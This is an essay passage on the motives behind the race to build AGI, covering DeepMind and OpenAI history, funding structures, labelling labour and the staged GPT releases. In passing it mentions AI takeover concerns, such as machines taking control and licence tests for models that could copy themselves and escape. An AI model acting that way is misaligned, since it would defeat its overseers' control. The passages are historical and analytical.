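AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol fits the discovery explanation best. A Go player has around 250 legal moves at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, so no computer can get far by trying every sequence of moves. David Silver, Hassabis and colleagues had explained in Nature that January how they got around this. They trained a neural network, the policy network, on about 30 million positions from strong human players' games until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time. Versions of the network then played one another and improved by trial and error. The team used those games to train another network, the value network, to estimate who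 would win from any position.

During a game the program used both networks to steer a search. From each position it explored the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is how well the move has turned out in the search so far, and *P*(*a*) is the policy network's estimate of the chance that a strong human would play it. *N* counts all the tries from that position, *n*(*a*) counts the tries given to this move, and *c* is a constant. The program looks first at moves with a high *P*, so human habit guides the early search. As *N* grows, the program also tries moves it had neglected, and it can come to favor a move with a very low *P* if that move keeps turning out well.

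In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, beside one of Lee's. Players had long thought such a move too high that early in a game, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and lost the game. Metz, who was covering the match for Wired, reported that Fan Hui, a professional AlphaGo had beaten the previous autumn, called move 37 "not a human move".

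Silver checked the program's figures and found that *P*, the policy network's estimate of the chance that a strong player would make the move, had been about one in 10,000. The search chose it anyway. This mattered to the program's makers because a program that could only imitate people would be little use for making discoveries, and this one had started from human games and found a good move that strong players would almost never make. People could still find such moves too. Two games later, Lee won his only game of the match with a move that the program had also rated at about one in 10,000.

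Hassabis immediately thought of biology. The Wire describes him on a Seoul street at midnight, turning from the celebrations to say that protein folding was now within reach. A camera crew was following him, so this is one of the few famous scenes in these histories that do not depend on anyone's memory. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had spent fifty years trying to predict the shape from the chain. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments could determine them. The company published the code in 2021, and by 2022 it had put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free.

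A founder who cared mainly about money would have been unlikely to give all that away. But AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, and it poses little of the danger people fear from AGI. The version that succeeded took about eleven days to train on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which is very little computing compared with a large language model. Hassabis had therefore found a way to answer some of his questions about nature without first solving intelligence. He told The Guardian in 2025 that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer and produced more work like AlphaFold.

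### Speed, secrecy and release

Curiosity explains why people started working on AGI and why they persisted when they got little attention. It also explains some of the hurry, since scientific credit goes to whoever publishes first. But this also gives scientists a strong reason to publish, so the labs' growing secrecy must have another cause. When DeepMind presented AlphaFold 3 in Nature in May 2024, it withheld the code others needed to test it. Scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use. By then Hassabis was also running Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that uses the technology.

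Curiosity explains commercial release worst of all. Knowles recounts that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and demanded that DeepMind build a language model of its own. Five months after the launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. But ChatGPT had already shown that a machine could hold a conversation, so curiosity alone should have made building another one less urgent.

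Scientists driven by curiosity were still free to choose whom they worked for and on what. Metz (2023) reports in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that Hinton gave up a post at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s and moved to Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, kept his main post at a university in Montreal when Hinton went to Google. After ChatGPT's release he turned to safety research, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

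Hinton changed course in May 2023, when he left Google at 75. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports him as saying that he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". He was also ready to retire, so his resignation is weaker evidence of a change of mind than his new forecast. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but TechPowerUp's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton Departs Google* (2023) quotes him as saying "I no longer think that". His belief that the danger was much nearer could explain why he changed course, even if he was as curious as before.

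For years, Hinton paraphrased Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous. Metz reported that Hinton had stopped doing this and now consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." In 2015 Hinton had dismissed the usual arguments as less than the truth, so the Oppenheimer paraphrase is probably the more candid answer.

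Defenders of the discovery explanation can reply that the research needed money, and that taking the money led to the haste, the secrecy and the products. DeepMind's finances support this reply. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing more, partly because the company had become too expensive for him. The Digitopoly reviewer points out that public funders in Britain gave Hassabis nothing, while America's National Science Foundation gave the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li half a million dollars in 2009 for ImageNet, the picture collection used in the contest that Hinton's students won. A grant of that size would not have kept an AGI company going for long. Google could fund DeepMind, and once ChatGPT threatened Google's business, Hassabis was in a weak position to refuse what Google wanted in return.

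This reply is right about how dependent DeepMind became, but it means that curiosity explains mainly the first step, because after 2022 the executives setting the deadlines had a business to protect. Hassabis also had an alternative to selling. As the LessWrong reviewer notes, OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. And Google can't have caused all the hurry, because Hassabis already disliked the slow pace of academic science as a doctoral student, years before Google owned his company.

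## The explanation from interest, ideology and self-deception

Several writers think the real causes are not the ones the builders give, such as fear of a worse rival and scientific curiosity. Hao describes a company that behaves like an empire and uses its mission to justify its actions. Olson puts more weight on money and the founders' egos. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky started, suspect that the builders never took in their own warnings.

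### OpenAI as an empire

Hao defines empires by what they take. In a passage that C-VILLE Weekly quotes from her book, she writes that the old empires extracted resources and exploited the labour of the people they subjugated. She thinks AI companies do something similar when they train models on other people's writing and art, and build data centres that need a great deal of land, power and water. She concedes in the book's opening that the companies do not use the open violence of the colonial powers.

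The comparison is relevant to motive only once she adds ideology. Colonialism, she told Scientific American, is "the fusion of capitalism and ideology". European empires claimed to bring civilisation, and OpenAI promises AGI that will benefit all of humanity. The promise also needs a threatening rival. According to Latin American Post's *Latin America Watches AI’s Empire Extract Power, Data, And Water*, one chapter traces how OpenAI presented first Google and later China as the bad empire, so that people would give their data, capital and deference to OpenAI as the good one. On this reading, the pre-emption argument helps the company gain power, because a frightening enough rival lets it act without asking permission.

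Hao's best evidence about labour comes from Nairobi. In 2021 OpenAI was preparing to sell its language models more widely and needed a filter to catch the worst of their output. It hired Sama, a contractor that had also moderated posts for Facebook, to label examples of such text. Some came from the internet, and OpenAI generated others by prompting its own models to produce them. Daily Maverick (2025), quoting Hao's book, puts the total at hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

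Mophat Okinyi worked on the team that reviewed sexual content. According to Deck's account of the book, he had to review 15,000 items a month for less than $13 a day, or about 700 items each working day at roughly two cents apiece. Some of the items described parents raping their children. He became depressed, which contributed to his wife's decision to leave him.

Billy Perrigo had broken the story in TIME in January 2023. He reported that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under contracts worth about $200,000 in total, and that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 of that hourly rate. Sama replied that its fee also had to cover its other costs. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and for looking after their mental health.

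A lab that sincerely wanted to reach AGI first for safety's sake would also have wanted this filter, so we can't infer from the work why OpenAI was building language models. We can infer slightly more from the pay. On Perrigo's figures, doubling the workers' take-home pay would have cost at most about $32,000 and would not have helped any rival catch up, so the race can't excuse the low wages. With so little money at stake, indifference explains them better than greed. This fits Hao's view, given to Cadwalladr (2026) in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that the trouble is structural. She thinks replacing a bad executive with a good one would not change the fact that a few people make decisions for billions who have no formal way to answer back.

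Sama's earlier work for Facebook complicates Hao's thesis, though. Deck points out that Silicon Valley's consumer companies had chased growth in much the same way for two decades, with serious harm in poorer countries, and that Hao spends little time on them. Facebook was not founded to build AGI, and if companies without that mission behave the same way, ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to explain the conduct.

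### Believers and the uses of belief

Scientists do not agree on what human intelligence is, so nobody can measure how close a machine has come to it. Hao infers that a company pursuing AGI can define it to suit itself. When OpenAI started, most scientists looked down on the term "AGI", so the company attracted a small group who already believed in it. She calls the result quasi-religious because they believed without scientific evidence.

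In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), Hao divides believers in AGI into "boomers", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect extinction. Both groups think AGI is near and conclude that they should control it themselves. A warning of extinction can therefore serve a lab as well as a promise of abundance. When Hao asked each group whether Altman was one of them, both said yes.

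In 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, Altman quoted on his blog a saying that successful people build companies, more successful people build countries, and the most successful build religions. He added that the easiest way to build a religion was to start a company. He was writing about founders in general, but Hao believes he later applied the idea to OpenAI, choosing a nonprofit with a grand mission to attract researchers and goodwill because he had started late and could not outspend Google. Sutskever's remark in 2016 that sharing the science was useful for recruitment shows that the founders did consider the practical benefits of their ideals.

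She also told Cadwalladr that in 2019 she asked Brockman why anyone should spend billions on this problem in particular, and that he paused for about 12 seconds. The pause is weak evidence, because she was describing it nearly seven years later and people hesitate over questions for many reasons.

If OpenAI's staff held their belief like a religion, most of them were presumably sincere, as most missionaries were. Hao's account would then explain how they came to the belief and who gained from it, but not show that they were lying about their reasons. She also doubts that AI will ever develop agency of its own, but even if she is right, the founders could have sincerely feared that it would and acted on that fear.

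The comparison with religion fits the early years better than the later ones, because from 2020 researchers could check believers' predictions about scaling against measured error. Hao told Scientific American that roughly three-quarters of long-standing researchers outside the industry did not think the field was on the path to AGI. She seems to have been referring to a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, but its respondents answered the narrower question of whether scaling up existing approaches would achieve AGI.

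People who sincerely fear AGI should respond differently to proposals to restrict their own company than people who use the fear to justify their work. Hao says that when senators asked Altman about jobs, copyright and the environment, he turned their attention to rogue systems that did not yet exist. The transcript of his May 2023 hearing only partly supports this. He did propose licences for future models above some level of capability, with tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. But when Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his own 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs, Altman talked about jobs. If he had been using extinction to change the subject, he would very likely have brought it up then.

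OpenAI's record in Europe is better evidence for Hao's account. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the strictest category of a planned AI law, while Altman publicly called for regulation. Two years later he told the Senate that rules should be light because of competition with China. He may have sincerely changed his mind because of new facts about China, but the lobbying and his later position both favored a lighter burden on OpenAI.

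OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a cleaner test. The company promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The promise follows from the pre-emption argument and would make no sense for a company that wanted power for itself. But OpenAI kept the right to judge when the condition was met, and in 2026 it was competing hard with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety.

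### Disputes over Hao's figures

Hao's critics have mostly attacked her numbers, especially the thousandfold error about water in Cerrillos. Masley puts the planned data centre's likely water use at about 22% of the district's consumption and 3% of the municipal system that supplies it. He also published Hao's first reply to him, which explained how her checks had missed the error. He quotes her as saying that the water authority did not respond to her questions, so she and her collaborator asked Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the story, and they corroborated the figure. These sources may have been relying on the same mislabelled document.

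Masley and Hao also disagree about how much AI's water use matters. Undark reports that the Google data centre with the highest water use, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, while an American golf course can use up to 2 million. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told Undark that there was no national water crisis but that a data centre in an area already short of water would be a big problem. Hao's examples come from such areas. In Uruguay, which was suffering a severe drought, the scholar Daniel Pena had to sue the environment ministry to find out how much water a planned Google data centre would use, and he won in 2023.

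The secrecy supports her claim about power better than the amount of water does. Even if all her figures were right, they would show who bore the burdens of AI but wouldn't explain why anyone wanted to build it.

### The capped-profit company

The cost of computing is a more ordinary explanation, because no donor could keep up with its growth for long. OpenAI spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, roughly a quarter of its costs, while DeepMind's total expenses that year were about $442 million. In 2018 OpenAI's researchers calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year.

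On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and staff could receive profits up to a fixed limit, and everything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Very few investments do that well, so the cap would cost investors almost nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, which is what its founders thought AGI would make it.

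Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that selling a product was the most obvious way to pay for computing power but said this would change the company's focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which meant OpenAI would spend much of the money on Microsoft's computing services. Eleven months later OpenAI released its first commercial product, paid access to its language models.

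Microsoft's reasons were commercial. In June 2019 Scott emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training large models. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

Later deals brought Microsoft's total to $13 billion. Fortune reported in 2023, from documents it had seen, that once the first investors had their capital back, Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion. It would then take 49% until it had made $92 billion, about seven times its investment. Other investors and staff would take another 49% until they had made about $150 billion. Together these limits come close to the figure of more than $250 billion in the court's ruling.

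Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to tie that decision to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. The reported agreement strongly supports Hao's claim that AGI means whatever is convenient for OpenAI.

OpenAI, which investors then valued at about $500 billion, abolished the cap in October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26% of the ordinary shares and Microsoft about 27%. Altman had told staff in May that a cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not if there were many successful AGI companies.

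A rough calculation shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Let *P* be all the profits OpenAI ever pays out, in billions of dollars, and take the cap as $250 billion. Under the cap the nonprofit would receive about *P* − 250, and under the new arrangement it receives 0.26*P*. The two are equal when

$$P - 250 = 0.26P,$$

which gives a *P* of about 338. This ignores the order of payments, any planned rise in the cap and the nonprofit's later dilution.

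| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Almost nothing | $26 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The restructuring leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse off if the founders are right about AGI. The founders had written the profit cap specifically for the second case, and they gave it up once investors began to think that case might happen. This is the strongest point in favour of the interest explanation. But SoftBank had made part of a very large investment conditional on the restructuring. A sincere believer in pre-emption could reply that the founders gave investors the profits they wanted in order to stay in the race, because a careful lab can't protect anyone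 if it runs out of money.

The founders' personal stakes help to separate these accounts, because a lab needs money to race but its founders don't need billions each. Brockman's journal and his stake of almost $30 billion support the explanation from interest. Altman fits it less well, because he told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. That makes greed a poor explanation of what he did, though he may still have wanted power or status.

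### Ego, owners and labour

Olson's *Supremacy* looks at power. In a personal review also titled *Supremacy*, Vincent (2025) quotes a passage he attributes to the book. According to the passage, the founders saw early how powerful AGI might be, believed that they alone were qualified to control it, and were driven more by "power and ego" than by the greater good. Vincent's quotations call for some caution because he also wrongly states that DeepMind began as a nonprofit.

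Olson's own reporting provides better evidence. In May 2021 she reported in The Wall Street Journal that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI, and that Google had just ended the talks. The founders would not have bothered if they cared only about money, but they might have if they wanted power, since independence would also have left them with more of it. The failure of the talks is clearer evidence about the structural constraints on DeepMind, which by then depended on Google's money and could not insist on independence.

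The investors' motives require less guesswork. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who has written for *Jacobin*, argues in Obsolete that people should think of AGI as a machine that produces labour. Owners have long used machines to replace some workers, but they have always needed people to do the remaining work. AGI would remove that need. The world's workers earn more than $50 trillion a year, so even a 1% chance of capturing 1% of that is worth $5 billion a year on average to an investor, regardless of his views on the risk of extinction.

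*Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Jacobin's review of Lovely's book, describes a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't just give a hard problem to Claude, which then solves it within minutes. Lovely traces losses like this engineer's and the risk of catastrophe to the same causes, including competitive pressure and concentrated power. He expects unregulated companies to do as much alignment work as helps them compete. He also thinks leaders often invoke foreign adversaries cynically, and that this helps create the race they warn about.

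His account explains well why so much money went into AI after ChatGPT. It explains much less about why DeepMind's founders started in 2010.

### A danger that did not feel real

Yudkowsky and Soares spoke to many of the founders before they started their companies. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they think cynicism, such as that of an engineer who takes the salary because the world will end anyway, is only part of the explanation. They quote Musk, who said in June 2025 that he would rather be a participant than a spectator, and that even if AI turned out badly he would at least like to be alive to see it.

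They argue instead that clever people have often harmed themselves through their own work. Max Valier, an Austrian who built rocket cars, died when an experimental engine exploded in 1930. Isaac Newton made himself ill with mercury during decades of alchemy. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and insisted that it was safe, gave himself lead poisoning. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker, disputed the evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. He died of colon cancer, which they say is 39% more common among long-term smokers.

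Financial interest could explain two of these examples. Midgley worked for General Motors, which profited from leaded petrol, and Fisher was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. The paper also acknowledges that Newton, Midgley and Fisher persuaded themselves that something dangerous was safe, whereas several heads of AI labs say openly that their work could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that people get used to risk. Structural engineers aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over a bridge's first fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, at least 10,000 times higher, and pointed out that this leaves a 75 to 90% chance that everything goes fine. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with anaesthesia, where death rates stayed between 1 and 10 per 10,000 for more than two decades. Doctors thought those rates were good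 by the standards of surgery until simple monitoring rules cut them about a hundredfold.

The comparison with bridges leaves out the pre-emption argument. An engineer who refuses to build an unsafe bridge does not expect a competitor to build a worse one and send all of humanity across it. If she did, she might be right to build a bridge with a 10% chance of collapse to prevent one with a 20% chance. But she would probably devote almost all her resources to reducing the 10%. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligent systems. Fortune reported the following May, citing people familiar with the team assigned to this work, that the team never received anything close to that amount.

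Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that many builders accept the arguments without feeling them. In 2015 Altman said in public that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be great companies. They think this remark shows what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", because it expresses no grief or horror. They doubt that people who talk this way have pictured their friends dead. Altman could also discuss the danger soberly, as he did in emails to Musk that year. But he was writing to a rich man who feared AI, so we can't tell from the emails what he felt.

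Their most useful point is that the people who founded AI companies had found some way to believe that things would be fine. In 2015, people who called the danger unacceptable mostly got puzzled looks, and they did not start such companies. This selection could produce overconfident founders even if all of them were honest and none had a special motive.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review of their book, offers a simpler reason for most people's calm: they don't really believe anyone can or will build superintelligence. That may be true of the public, but it can hardly explain the calm of founders who were raising money to build AGI.

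The self-deception explanation is hard to test because almost any behaviour can be made to fit it. If a founder is calm, we can say he does not feel the danger, and if he sounds alarmed, we can say he may not mean it. The best evidence would come from choices that nobody expected to become public, such as whether people who predicted catastrophe within ten years were saving for retirement. Roose's remark that private estimates of the risk are often much higher than public ones is some evidence against the idea that founders exaggerate the danger to sound visionary, though a person can privately estimate a high risk and still not feel the danger.

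### Staff who gave up money

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit papers that forbade criticism. Roose reported in The New York Times that the refusal put at risk vested shares worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of Kokotajlo's net worth. OpenAI promised in May not to cancel anyone's vested shares, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused. Similarly, Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested.

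Both men's choices are strong evidence that some people inside the labs believed the warnings. They are much weaker evidence about the people who stayed, and if the most worried employees tend to leave, the remaining staff will become less worried on average over time. Hao told Democracy Now! that when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, a share sale that would have let some employees cash out millions of dollars had not yet closed. Some feared losing money they might already have committed to a house, and she thinks this helped unite employees behind Altman.

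Founders' promises to give their money away are harder to interpret. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and his co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. At Anthropic's listing price, that would leave the seven of them with about $30 billion, or more than $4 billion each. Keeping the pledge would be good evidence that money was not their main motive, but it would not rule out a desire for power, because giving away $120 billion also brings a great deal of influence.

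### Warnings from before the money

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry.

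The idea that machines could escape human control is much older than the AI industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Legg discussed the dangers in his 2008 doctoral thesis. Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety, Mallaby says in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, so their concern predated DeepMind.

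The industry could still have used an old fear to raise money. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that by 2015 an executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world, from funders who perhaps believed it more sincerely than the executive did. Musk's donations to OpenAI fit that description. Thiel was already backing both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind in 2010, so the people worried about AI and its wealthy backers were not entirely separate groups.

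Warnings about AGI also directly attracted people to building it. Altman posted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many builders interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly needling a critic, but the introduction to Thiel supports his claim about DeepMind.

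Legg's 2011 public warning is the hardest case for the interest explanation, because it was an unlikely way to win customers for a new company. It is less of a problem for the self-deception explanation, since Legg went on building DeepMind after the warning.

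## Did surprising capabilities make the labs more cautious?

A developer who fears losing control of AI ought to worry when a model does something nobody expected, because it shows that the developer can't fully predict what it is building. OpenAI had several such surprises between 2017 and 2023. In that time it became more careful about what it released and to whom, but it kept training larger models.

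| Model | Announced | Parameters | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review-reading network | April 2017 | About 82 million | Anyone |
| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | Anyone |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | OpenAI only; the public got the full model that November |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | Approved customers, through OpenAI's servers |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undisclosed | Paying subscribers, and developers from a waiting list |

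These models are now history, and the systems of 2026 are far more capable than any of them.

### The sentiment neuron

In early 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). Its only task was to predict the next character. The network kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, called units. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

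The researchers then tested whether the summary was useful for other tasks. They fitted a simple formula that used the units to sort reviews into positive and negative, with a penalty for relying on many units. It needed surprisingly few. One unit closely tracked whether the writer was pleased, and it alone correctly sorted 92.3% of a large set of film reviews, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed this unit at a positive value, the network wrote happy reviews, and at a negative value it mostly wrote complaints.

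The team was "very surprised" by the result, according to the OpenAI post that announced it, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). They took it as a sign of what large networks in general could learn by predicting what comes next, and proposed making the models bigger and trying the same thing with video. Neither the post nor the paper mentions any risk, which is understandable, since a program that can tell a happy customer from an angry one poses little threat.

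The surprise was also narrower than it sounds. Radford and colleagues chose Amazon reviews because they wanted the network to learn sentiment, and it did. They just didn't expect to find nearly all of it in one unit, and "nearly all" may be too strong. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted that unit and retrained the formula on the rest. Accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences went from 91.76% to 91.87%, so the other units held plenty of information about sentiment. A hundred units picked at random usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Donnelly and Roegiest did find a similar unit in a network they trained themselves, so the original wasn't a fluke.

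The network also did less well outside product reviews. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, a much simpler method based on counting short phrases was slightly more accurate. A cautious reader in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that the network worked well only in one narrow area. Radford and Sutskever continued the work with two colleagues. They replaced the network with the transformer, a newer design from Google, trained it on books, and published the first GPT in June 2018.

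### Amodei's memo and a video game

Dario Amodei was less likely than most to be surprised by any of this. In 2017 he wrote a memo for his colleagues at OpenAI called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Roose published part of it in *The Essay That Started the AI Race* in October 2026. Amodei argued that most researchers were being too clever, and that intelligent behaviour came mainly from "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity" that learned from a rich environment. He compared this to making snowflakes, which nobody can assemble from bits of ice but which eventually form in a large enough chamber at the right temperature and humidity. He had already seen speech recognition improve this way at the Chinese company Baidu.

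Amodei applied the same idea to safety. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute wanted to build elaborate protections against a model going wrong. According to Roose, Amodei thought it better to get the broad conditions of training right and let models learn for themselves what was safe. He therefore had a reason to see scaling and safety as parts of one programme, and he could test both on a bigger model.

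Roose says the memo may have started the AI race, because OpenAI scaled up its language models to test it, and several early employees told him that it changed their minds. Their testimony is good evidence that the memo mattered inside the company, but weaker evidence that it came first. Radford and Sutskever had publicly suggested larger next-step predictors in April 2017, and both co-wrote the first GPT paper, while Amodei did not. Roose also had a reason to emphasize the memo's importance, since he published it the day before his book came out, in a post that asked readers to buy the book.

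The memo is 26 pages long, according to Znews, a Vietnamese news site. Roose published the first ten and describes the rest as dense, technical and mainly about Amodei's arguments against other safety researchers. The pages he left out would be the most useful for judging how seriously Amodei had thought about the danger before he proposed to scale.

The more dramatic result of that year came in August 2017, when an OpenAI program that had learned by playing against itself beat a leading professional at a one-on-one version of Dota 2, a multiplayer battle game. Musk boasted about the win on Twitter that evening, and soon afterwards posted that AI was "vastly more risk than North Korea". He also told his colleagues, in an email that OpenAI later released, that the win was "the triggering event" for the company's next step, which meant raising far more money. Within weeks, the founders began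 fighting over who would control the new company.

Work on the game had already changed the founders' idea of what AGI would cost. OpenAI says it found that it needed much more computing power than it had imagined. On 12 July 2017, Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year, but that they had reason to believe less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. He was probably far too optimistic, since by late 2026 OpenAI's computing commitments were about 75 times that. At the time, though, the estimate made AGI look affordable to a determined group.

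That November, just after OpenAI's success with the game, Amodei spoke to national security officials in Washington about AI that could teach itself and act autonomously, according to the profile *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion...* So OpenAI's staff treated the result as a warning and passed it on to people in government, but they also used it to plan a bigger budget.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

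GPT-2 was the first model OpenAI held back because of what it could do. Radford, Amodei, Sutskever and three colleagues described it in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). GPT-2 had the same basic design as GPT but about thirteen times as many parameters. It learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, by training on the text of 8 million web pages.

The team had removed non-English pages from the training data. When they gave the model some pairs of French and English sentences followed by a new French one, it still produced a rough translation, which they called surprising. It scored 11.5 on the usual 100-point scale for machine translation, far below the 33.5 of the best system trained without paired texts. The researchers searched their data for an explanation and found about 10 megabytes of French that their filter had missed, in a collection of 40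 gigabytes. The model could also summarise an article if someone typed "TL;DR:" after it, but its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

These abilities were weak, but nobody had trained the model for them. The text it wrote was more impressive, and on 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release the full model, because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

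In a podcast interview that spring, the host asked Brockman which harms had worried OpenAI. He began by saying that language models were clearly getting qualitatively better as they got larger, and that GPT-2 was just a scaled-up version of the previous year's model. He attributed the caution to this trend, because later models would be more dangerous, but the trend was also the best argument for building them.

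OpenAI released the next two sizes in May and August and the full model on 5 November. It staggered the releases so it could watch for misuse at each stage and give others time to prepare. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Withholding it was also becoming less effective, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

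Some researchers accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, and the decision did make the model famous. But OpenAI had said in its charter of April 2018, ten months before it had this model to promote, that safety concerns would lead it to publish less in future. This makes its caution look more sincere. It also means that surprise at the model's capabilities can't fully explain the caution, since OpenAI already planned to hold something back eventually.

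The staged release was a precaution against misuse by other people. It could have slowed a spammer, but it would have done nothing about the danger Legg and Altman had written about, a model that was dangerous in its makers' own hands. It also did not slow the research. Less than seven months after releasing the full model, OpenAI announced one more than a hundred times larger.

### A surprise-free curve

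The measurements that tied a model's error to its size appeared in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan, Amodei and eight colleagues. Written out in full, the curve for a model with *N* parameters was

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}.$$

*L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. A more intuitive measure is $e^L$, roughly the number of equally likely tokens to which the model has narrowed its prediction.

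For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, the formula gives an *L* of about 2.30, and $e^{2.30}$ is about 10. For 175 billion parameters it gives 1.60, and $e^{1.60}$ is about 5. A model the size of GPT-3 should therefore be about half as undecided as one the size of GPT-2. The largest model in the study had only about 1.5 billion parameters, so the second figure was a forecast, and a bold one. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 a few months later, the error continued to follow the trend with only small deviations. (The exact recipe was wrong in one important respect. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that OpenAI had been making its models too big for the amount of text it trained them on.)

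Amodei now had measurements to back his argument of 2017, and the next model was less of a gamble.

Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that the smooth progress on their curve "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared it to economic growth, where the steady total can't show which inventions are behind it. That possibility might have worried a cautious developer or attracted an eager one, and OpenAI went ahead.

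### GPT-3

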